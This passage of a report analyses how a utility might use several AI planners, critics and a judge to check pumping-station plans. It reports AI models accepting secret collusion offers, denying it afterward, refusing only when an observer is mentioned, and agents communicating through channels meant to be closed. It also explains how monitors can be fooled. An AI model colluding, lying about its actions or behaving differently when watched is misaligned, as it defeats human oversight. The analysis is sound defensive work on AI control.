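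Each proposer still has an incentive to betray the other. If it exposes its rival while the rival stays silent, it gets its own feature for certain, which is worth 1. If the rival exposes it, it gets 0 whether or not it exposes the rival. Exposing is therefore never worse and sometimes better for a proposer that treats the rival's choice as fixed. Drexler's argument relies on incentives of this kind. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to predict one another well enough that betraying a silent partner is not a realistic option, because whatever reasoning leads one to betray would lead the other to do the same.

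Yudkowsky accepts that people could keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubts that weak systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answers that such systems could still do excellent work in engineering, planning and adversarial testing. The disagreement matters less for the utility, which only wants sound software for its pumps. If its planners are capable enough for that but too weak to predict one another reliably, both Yudkowsky and Drexler could accept the panel.

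Yudkowsky also worries that systems designed to detect one another's deceptions have to reason about deception and other minds. He would rather build a system that thinks about a single technical problem, and stop the work if the system starts to reason about minds. The utility can partly follow this advice by asking critics to look for physical failures, such as a main that bursts when a sensor sticks. Critics can find these without considering what the proposer intended.

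An intermediate view accepts Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups, but agrees with Yudkowsky that collusion in an unconstrained two-player debate becomes close to certain as the players become more capable. This view also favours giving AI systems tasks in which they can affect how fast a result arrives but not whether it is correct. The chip-verification method described earlier works this way, so colluding models could not get a false result accepted.

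### How large the panel has to be

A simple model shows how the two arguments depend on different assumptions. Suppose *n* models all know about a hidden fault and any one of them can expose it. Each gains *g* if the fault stays hidden and loses *L* if another model exposes it. A model that exposes the fault itself receives a reward *b*. If each of the others exposes it independently with probability *d*, all of them stay silent with probability S = (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹. Silence then pays if

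S × g − (1 − S) × L > b.

With *g* and *L* both set to 10, the reward has to exceed the following amounts to make exposure the better choice.

| Models that know of the fault | Each exposes it with probability 5% | With probability 1% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 20 | No reward needed | 6.5 | 10 |

If each model has a 5% chance of defecting, a panel of 20 makes collusion unprofitable even without a reward, as Drexler expects. A two-player debate needs a reward almost as large as the models' entire potential gain from colluding. In the last column, the models can rely on one another completely, as Yudkowsky expects of very capable systems, and adding participants does nothing to deter collusion. The gain from a hidden aim could then be far larger than any reward the utility can offer.

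The model assumes independent decisions, which is unrealistic for copies of the same system. Twenty copies with the same information may all stay silent or all speak up, so they provide hardly more protection than two. The utility's panel has closer to eight participants than 20, and not all of them will know about a given fault.

It also assumes that the judge will act on a fault once it is exposed. A judge that colludes with the proposer can dismiss every valid objection, however many critics there are. The utility can reduce this risk by having an engineer review a random fifth of the dismissed objections. If the judge wrongly dismissed ten objections, the chance that the engineer would review none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Using a human judge removes the risk of collusion among models at this step, but two colluding debaters can still persuade the human, since neither will point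 out what the other has left out.

### Matching choices without messages

Tacit coordination usually relies on *focal points*, options that stand out to everyone. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on such tasks and compared them with people.

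The human answers came from earlier experiments with about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants in each city answered 14 multiple-choice questions under three instructions: pick any option, guess what another participant would pick, or coordinate with another participant. To score a group, Aharon and colleagues multiplied the chance that two of its members chose the same option by the number of options. Choosing at random gives a score of about 1.

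| Group | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models, Amsterdam questions | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models, Amsterdam questions | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, Nottingham questions | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models, Nottingham questions | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models often matched one another better than people did, but they matched almost as well when just asked to pick. Asking them to coordinate instead raised their scores by only 0.15 to 0.29, compared with 0.73 for people in Amsterdam and 0.98 for people in Nottingham. Most of the models' agreement therefore came from shared habits rather than from predicting one another. Planners like these would be more likely to leave out the same precaution because they share a blind spot than because they tacitly coordinate.

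The models in each row of the table came from one family, and they matched more often than models from a mixed group did. People did clearly better than the mixed group on the Nottingham questions that involved guessing or coordinating. On one of these questions, which offered five prizes, two people asked to coordinate chose the same prize 87% of the time, while two models did so 54% of the time. The models matched slightly more often, 56% of the time, when they weren't asked to coordinate.

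When Aharon and colleagues let two OpenAI models reason for longer, their scores did not improve and sometimes fell. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the list was in random order. An easy precaution for the utility would be to list components and suppliers in a different random order in each proposer's brief, so that planners that favour the first item don't all favour the same one.

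A single sentence in the instructions, however, made a large difference. Telling the models to choose the option most relevant to human culture raised the Qwen models' Amsterdam score for coordinating from 1.92 to 2.80. A hint in a shared brief could have a similar effect on planners, even if its author only meant to be helpful.

Partly conflicting interests did not prevent coordination. In another game, two players each assigned every disk on a board to themselves or the other player, without seeing the other's choices. If they agreed on who should get a disk, that player received its value. If they disagreed, both lost 20% of its value. OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-oss-120B, played much like a cooperative player and left few disks contested. Each player had an incentive to claim more disks, but a stronger one to avoid disagreement. Rival proposers could have the same incentives if the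 utility rejected all plans whenever two of them conflicted.

These games involve far fewer choices than a plan does, and none of the models had a hidden aim. If two planners match on each choice half the time, a scheme that requires them to match on five unrelated details succeeds only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But some harmful schemes require them to match on only one obvious choice, such as leaving out the backup sensor. Tacit coordination is therefore more plausible for such an omission than for an elaborate hidden mechanism.

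### Whether models accept an offer to collude

A model may choose not to collude even when it can. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models a secret advantage to share with one other player in a game, either a private channel or secret advice. They explicitly described the advantage as unfair to the other players. The model could refuse without penalty, and the partner also had to agree.

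Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both the private channel and the advice at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When neutral wording replaced the statement that the advantage was unfair, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the private channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel 100% of the time and the advice 49% of the time.

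Zeng and Rudzicz later repeated the offers with four newer models. The table gives acceptance rates when the instructions did not mention any observer.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Advice, called unfair | Advice, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
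| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The newer models refused openly unfair offers more often, but their refusals depended heavily on the wording, and someone who wanted planners to collude wouldn't have to call the arrangement unfair. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every offer when the instructions mentioned an outside evaluator, even if they stated that the evaluator couldn't see its decision. A utility that announces a test for collusion may therefore see less of it during the test than in normal use.

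The utility also cannot rely on asking the models afterwards, so system records are better evidence. When an observer could see only the model's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted a secret advantage, the two OpenAI models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

One result supports Drexler by showing that a single unwilling participant can block many schemes. GPT-4.1 accepted every openly unfair offer of a private channel, but only 30% of its attempts led to an alliance, because it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and that model refused. When the offer was secret advice, 3% of its attempts succeeded. This protection would be weaker with neutral wording, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 willing to take part.

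In one of the games, players bluffed about their cards and the next player could challenge the bluff, much as a critic challenges a plan. After two small models gained a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. A proposer that colludes with a critic might benefit in a similar way.

The players were trying to win, which made an unfair advantage attractive. Without the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted openly unfair advice 14% of the time, down from 100%, though it still always accepted the private channel. Accepting an advantage in a game is also different from agreeing to damage a town's waterworks. The results show that the utility can't assume its planners would refuse to collude, but the acceptance rates are not estimates of how often they would.

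### Checking that the planners are separate

Running planners in separate sessions doesn't prevent collusion if they can still communicate. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

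The utility should therefore test the separation. It can put an invented valve number in one proposer's brief and search the other plans, files and logs for it. If the number turns up, information has leaked. Otherwise, the utility knows only that this detail did not spread, so engineers still need to check which services the sessions share. They should repeat the check during the project, because a channel closed on the first day may open later.

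### Countermeasures and their limits

Using models from different developers reduces shared mistakes only modestly, as described earlier, but it also makes shared aims less likely. A plan written by a human engineer adds a different kind of variety. When Aharon and colleagues asked a group made up equally of people and GPT-oss-120B to coordinate, it scored lower than people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

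Opposed rewards make collusion between a proposer and a critic less attractive. If the critic gains exactly what the proposer loses, no arrangement can increase their combined reward. This also prevents a less obvious form of collusion, in which the proposer inserts an easy fault for the critic to find. If the critic gained 5 points for the fault and the proposer lost only 3, the pair would gain 2 points each time.

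But the utility controls only the models' rewards, and the models may have acquired other goals during training. A proposer and a critic with opposite rewards can still both favor the remote login. Heavy penalties also encourage honest proposers to hide their mistakes. The utility can reduce this incentive by not penalizing faults that proposers correct themselves before criticism begins.

A reward for exposing a real flaw works best if every model on the panel can claim it, including rival proposers and the critic assigned to the flawed plan. The reward has to exceed what the critic would gain by staying silent, an amount the utility doesn't know. As with any objection, a model has to trace the failure before it can claim the reward.

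Removing shared memory makes it harder for models to keep promises. Suppose silence is worth *g* to a critic on every project, while exposing its partner is worth *b* once, after which the partner never cooperates again. Let δ be the value of the next project relative to the current one. Continued silence is worth g + δg + δ²g + …, or g/(1 − δ), so it pays if

δ ≥ 1 − g/b.

If exposure is worth three times as much to the critic as staying silent on one project, the critic stays silent as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Without memory, the partner can't reward or punish the critic for earlier choices, so the critic stays silent only if *g* is at least as large as *b*. The lack of memory no longer protects against collusion if records of earlier projects reach the models through an archive or later training. Copies of one model may not need memory to collude, because each can predict the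 other's choice by considering what it would do itself.

Unannounced pairings keep a proposer from knowing which critic will read its plan. Suppose two of six available critics would protect a proposer. If the utility assigns one critic at random, there is a one in three chance that the critic would protect the proposer. If it assigns two, the chance that both would is 2/6 × 1/5, or about 7%. If it assigns three, at least one would not. Critics might still recognise a partner's plan by its style. The utility can have another model rewrite every plan in the same style, as long as it keeps the originals in case the rewriting drops a precaution.

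The utility can also use the earlier test with deliberately removed precautions to find critics that are lenient only towards certain proposers, by comparing each critic's results across proposers. If a critic catches 80% of the missing precautions in most proposers' plans but only 50% in one proposer's, about 39 test plans in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. However, a critic that can tell planted faults from genuine ones can pass this test by reporting the planted ones, and still protect its partner by ignoring the genuine ones.

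### When one cause corrupts every planner

All these measures work best when proposers fail independently. Suppose each of three proposers has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning that it steers towards a particular hidden aim. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three are corrupt is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a shared cause corrupts all three with probability 5%. It could be tampered training data that several developers used, or a malicious instruction in a document that every planner reads. To keep each proposer's total risk at 10%, the remaining risk *p* has to satisfy

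0.05 + 0.95p = 0.10,

which gives *p* ≈ 5.3%. The probability that all three are corrupt is then

0.05 + 0.95p³ ≈ 5.01%,

about fifty times as high as with independent proposers. As with a flaw that the shared brief hides from everyone, adding proposers could not bring it below 5%. Each proposer looks exactly as trustworthy as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

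A common cause of corruption doesn't change the probability of drawing a corrupt proposer's plan for a single pumping station, which stays at 10% because each proposer still has a 10% chance of being corrupt. But if the same three proposers submit plans for five stations, a common cause raises the probability that all five winning plans come from corrupt proposers from 0.6% to 5.2%. This removes most of the protection the draw was meant to provide against such a series. The rule of one entry per independent proposer doesn't help if the utility has counted three proposers exposed to the same cause as independent.

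Making the shared cause less likely therefore helps more than adding proposers exposed to it. Halving its probability roughly halves the chance that everyone is corrupt. The utility can also add a proposer that the cause cannot reach. If a human engineer's plan has an independent 10% chance of serving the same hidden aim, the probability that all four proposers are corrupt falls to about 0.5%. The engineer has to work from the original drawings and without the models' help, since a plan drafted with one of the same models could be exposed to the shared cause.

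## Combining the steps: costs, residual risk and a test of the procedure

A plan that an engineer writes without the models' help protects well against errors with a shared cause, but it could take weeks. The utility doesn't have the resources to use every safeguard on every project, so it has to compare the effort each step takes with how much risk it removes.

### Four set-ups for one pumping station

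This example uses made-up figures for model runs and reviewer hours. A *model run* is one session in which a model writes, checks or criticises a plan. Reviewer hours are the time spent by engineers who know enough about pumps to judge a concern.

| Step | Model runs | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write one plan | 1 | 0 |
| Screen one plan | 2 | 1 |
| Pool the concerns from three plans and settle them | 3 | 4 |
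| Have a critic attack three plans, and rule on 24 objections | 12 | 8 |
| Draw one plan by lot | 0 | 1 |

The next table adds up these costs for four set-ups. Its last column gives the chance that the final plan doesn't deal with a stuck sensor. As before, a single planner misses the fault 20% of the time, and three planners with correlated errors all miss it 6.6% of the time.

| Set-up | Model runs | Reviewer hours | Chance that the sensor fault survives |
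|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | 3 | 1 | 20% |
| Three planners | 12 | 7 | 6.6% |
| Three planners and a critic | 24 | 15 | 3.3% or 5.3% |
| Three planners, a critic and a lottery | 24 | 16 | 3.3% or 5.3% |

The 3.3% figure is based on the critic catching half of the faults that all three planners missed. If it catches only a fifth of them because of shared blind spots, the figure rises to 5.3%.

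Half is probably optimistic for a critic that resembles the planners, because the faults that three planners have missed are harder than average. In the beta-binomial model behind the 6.6%, a fourth planner would miss such a fault with probability

(a + 3) / (a + b + 3) = 3.313 / 4.564 ≈ 0.73.

A critic no better at noticing faults than another planner would therefore catch about 27% of them and leave a risk of 4.8%. To reduce the risk to 3.3%, the critic has to be good at finding the particular faults that planners overlook.

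Reviews of scientific papers suggest that a second AI critic would add less than a human one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for an AI and a human and 3.4% for two humans. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey on AI reviews at a large AI conference, in which 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. These are opinions, so they don't show how many points the AI actually missed.

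Using three planners instead of one takes six more reviewer hours and lowers the risk by 13.4 percentage points. Adding the critic takes another eight hours and lowers the risk by a further 3.3 points at best and 1.3 at worst. Counting this fault alone, the critic is worth adding if a burst main costs the utility more than about 240 hours of an engineer's time in the better case, or about 600 in the worse one. A burst main could easily cost more than that, and the critic may find other faults too.

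The lottery doesn't change the risk from the sensor fault, because every plan has to deal with all the upheld concerns before it can enter the draw. Either someone noticed the stuck sensor and all the plans now handle it, or nobody did and none of them does. The lottery would affect the risk if the utility skipped the revisions and entered Plan A alongside Plan C, since the draw could then pick a plan with a fault that a proposer had already spotted.

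The lottery takes one hour, and it prevents a steering planner from winning every time. This matters most when the planner would have to win many projects to cause harm, as in the example of the five pumping stations.

### Reviewers' time runs out first

Suppose a model run costs $2 and an hour of an engineer's time costs $80. The full procedure then costs $48 for model runs and $1,280 for engineers' time, so the engineers account for 96% of the total cost. If each run cost ten times as much, the engineers' share would still be 73%.

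Extra planners also cost little compared with carrying out the plan. In Jiang and colleagues' tool-use experiments, the model that carried out a plan typically cost six times as much per task as the model that wrote it, mainly because it had to read long tool outputs. At that ratio, using three planners instead of one raises the model bill by about 29%, from 7 units to 9.

The utility can pay for more model runs at once, but it may have only two or three engineers who can judge an objection about pressure surges. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with the same kind of shortage, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer with the help of AI.

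By the end, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the number of changes per reviewer had doubled. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

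The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that it provides little evidence about hidden defects or how easy the code will be to maintain.

The company's developers were reviewing code changes, with a median size of 61 lines at the end of the study, and could undo a bad one, whereas a gap in the utility's plan may stay hidden until the utility has built everything on it. Engineers might also read a rare and important plan more carefully than the fortieth code change of the month. The study covers a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it. It supports the claim that review becomes the bottleneck when writing with AI takes little effort, but it does not estimate how many flaws in plans an overloaded engineer would miss.

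Suppose that, in the pump example, such overload leads the engineer to examine only half of the objections and dismiss the rest unread. A critic that raises half of the remaining faults then gets only a quarter of them fixed. The risk rises from 3.3% to 5.0%, so the utility would get little more from a good critic than from a poor one.

A second model could save some of these hours by screening the critic's objections before the engineer reads them. If only about 30% of the objections are valid, as in the earlier example, about 17 of the 24 are false, and dismissing them takes almost six of the engineer's eight hours. The second model would check whether each objection quotes the plan correctly and traces a complete failure. At one run per objection, this would cost another $48. If it removes half of the false objections, it saves nearly three hours, worth about $230. It may also remove some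 valid ones, so the engineer should still read a random sample of the rejected objections.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance what may go through without human review. For the utility, this could mean that an engineer must rule on every objection about pressure, while a model may settle objections about the display's layout.

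### Testing the procedure with planted omissions

The risk figures above rest on assumptions, so the utility should measure how often the procedure fails before relying on it. Engineers can run the whole procedure on a set of plans after removing a precaution from half of them, as in the earlier test for weak critics. They rewrite the text around each gap to hide it, and don't tell the models or the judge which plans they changed. They count a *miss* whenever an altered plan passes without the precaution, and a *false alarm* whenever the procedure rejects a sound plan or changes it for no good reason.

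What the engineers test depends on where they plant the flaw. If only one of the three plans lacks the check for false readings, comparing the plans will probably expose the omission. To find out whether the critic can catch what every planner missed, they have to remove the check from all three plans.

Testing the whole procedure also shows how losses accumulate across the steps. Suppose the critic notices 80% of the flaws, the judge upholds 90% of the valid objections, and 95% of the revisions fix the problem. Together, the steps remove only about 68% of the flaws (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95), even though each step looks good by itself.

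False alarms matter because a procedure that rejected every plan would never miss a flaw. An engineer who took no part in the test should examine each false alarm, since some of the plans assumed to be sound may contain real faults that nobody had noticed. In the comparison of scientific reviews, 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

A procedure that catches all 30 planted flaws could still miss nearly one flaw in ten. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in 30 independent tests is (1 − *m*)³⁰, which equals 0.05 when *m* ≈ 9.5%.

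| Planted flaws, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

With one miss in 30, the limit rises to 14.9%. Thirty flaws would still usually be enough to show which of the two risk figures is closer to the truth. A critic that catches half of what the planners missed would find about 15 of the 30, and one that catches a fifth would find about six.

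The test would also take a lot of reviewer time: 900 hours, at the rates above, to run 30 altered and 30 sound projects through three planners and a critic. The utility can reduce this by testing the models' part of the procedure separately on several hundred flaws, with engineers ruling on only a sample of the objections. An engineer will rarely fix a fault that no model has pointed out, so the models' miss rate is roughly the lowest the whole procedure could achieve.

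### Why a steering planner's flaws may be harder to find

Flaws that engineers plant in a finished plan often leave traces. If an engineer deletes the second sensor, the display may still have room for two readings, and a critic could notice the mismatch without understanding why the sensor matters. A steering planner can design the whole plan around the omission from the start. It can also answer the critic's objections, whereas no one defends a planted flaw unless the engineers assign a model to do it.

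Engineers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and they usually plant a variety, while a steering planner needs only one kind that works. Suppose there are ten kinds of flaw, and the procedure misses 2% of the flaws of nine kinds and 82% of those of the tenth. If the engineers plant all ten kinds equally often, they measure a miss rate of 10%. A steering planner that uses only the tenth kind succeeds 82% of the time.

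The utility should therefore report the miss rate for each kind of flaw as well as the average. It can also reward a separate model for writing complete plans that get a hidden flaw past the critic, and let that model see which earlier attempts succeeded. This comes closer to real steering, though that model could make the procedure look safer than it is by performing badly on purpose. Omissions from real accidents, such as the unanchored instrument pipe at Taum Sauk, show whether the procedure catches oversights that people actually make.

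### Google's Co-Scientist

Some research tools already combine several of these steps. The best documented is Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses and experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents with separate roles, all running on Gemini 2.0.

A scientist states a research goal, and a generation agent proposes hypotheses. A reflection agent reviews them, partly by breaking each one into assumptions and checking these separately. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs in a tournament, using a simulated debate for the strongest ones. It scores them with Elo ratings, a chess system in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. An evolution agent writes improved versions of the top-ranked hypotheses. These enter the tournament as new hypotheses instead of replacing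 the originals, so a bad revision can't damage a good idea. A meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and passes them on to the other agents.

Gottweis and colleagues tested several components by comparing results with and without them.

| Component | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search during review | Novelty score out of 10 for ideas that were already published (lower is better) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
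| Evolution | Correct answers to very hard science questions | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Meta-review, recent biology papers | How well review scores separate right ideas from wrong ones | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Meta-review, science questions | The same | 0.629 | 0.634 |

Search made the clearest difference, as expected when the reviewer can look up the published idea. The evidence that evolution helped is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11, and the comparison favours the improved answers because it used only the 134 of 150 questions on which an improved answer had ranked first.

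The meta-review scores measure the chance that a right idea gets a better review than a wrong one, so 0.5 is the same as tossing a coin. On the recent biology papers, the reviewer scored barely above 0.5 without the meta-review and only 0.597 with it. A utility that let an AI critic decide by itself whether a plan was sound might do no better.

Nobody tested the system without the ranking. The researchers compared two ways of instructing the ranking agent and found that simulated debate picked the better of two highly rated ideas more often than a plain comparison did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, cautions that debates, tournaments and reviewer agents usually consist of one model grading another. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a similar system that proposes, reviews and refines ideas before an Elo tournament. The system keeps a memory of which directions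 worked and which failed. This could save effort, but sharing a memory between the utility's proposers would make their plans more alike.

Human judgments of Co-Scientist are favourable but rest on little data. Experts ranked its output against that of three other models on 11 research goals. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and random ordering would give 2.5. In laboratory tests, three of five drugs that experts had picked from its suggestions inhibited leukaemia cells. So did one of three drugs tested after the system was told to avoid those with earlier evidence. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that the published results come only from biology and mostly concern simple hypotheses, such as that a certain drug will work against a certain disease.

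In the leukaemia study on drug combinations, an expert needed less than an hour to set the goal and about three hours to choose among the results, not counting the laboratory work. The laboratory work provided a check that the utility lacks, because a plan for a waterworks can't be tested in a small laboratory experiment.

The hour spent on the goal can decide the outcome. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) describes how the biochemist Anna Pertl used Co-Scientist to look for ways to attack a protein involved in many cancers. The system at first mistook the protein clusters she wanted to target for the drug. She and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting it before it produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. Without the correction, every agent would have worked on the wrong problem, just as every planner can pick up a false statement from a shared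 brief. When Pertl later repeated the request with the time and budget of a doctoral project, the system found no viable hypothesis.

Co-Scientist always favours the highest-rated ideas, which makes sense for a tool whose users test the results themselves. It has no safeguard against a model that steers the outcome by choosing among equally good ideas, so its results don't show how well a lottery would work.

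### Which steps to use

The right combination of steps depends on how much harm a single bad plan could do, how many acceptable plans there are, and whether the utility has a judge who can assess the objections. A lottery adds little when few plans are acceptable, and adding critics without a competent judge mostly produces more objections that nobody can settle.

| Harm from one bad plan | Acceptable plans | Competent judge | Steps to use |
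|---|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible | Few | Yes or no | One planner and the screening tests |
| Small, but many similar projects | Many | Yes or no | Three planners, screening, pooled concerns and a lottery |
| Serious | Few | Yes | Three to five planners, pooled concerns and critics, then the plan that the judge ranks best |
| Serious | Many | Yes | The same checks, then a lottery among the plans that have answered every upheld objection |
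| Serious | Few or many | Only for small questions | The same checks, with debate or simulation for claims too large to judge directly, and no approval while an essential claim remains unproven |
| Serious | Few or many | No | No construction until the utility has found a judge or reduced the project to parts that someone can assess |
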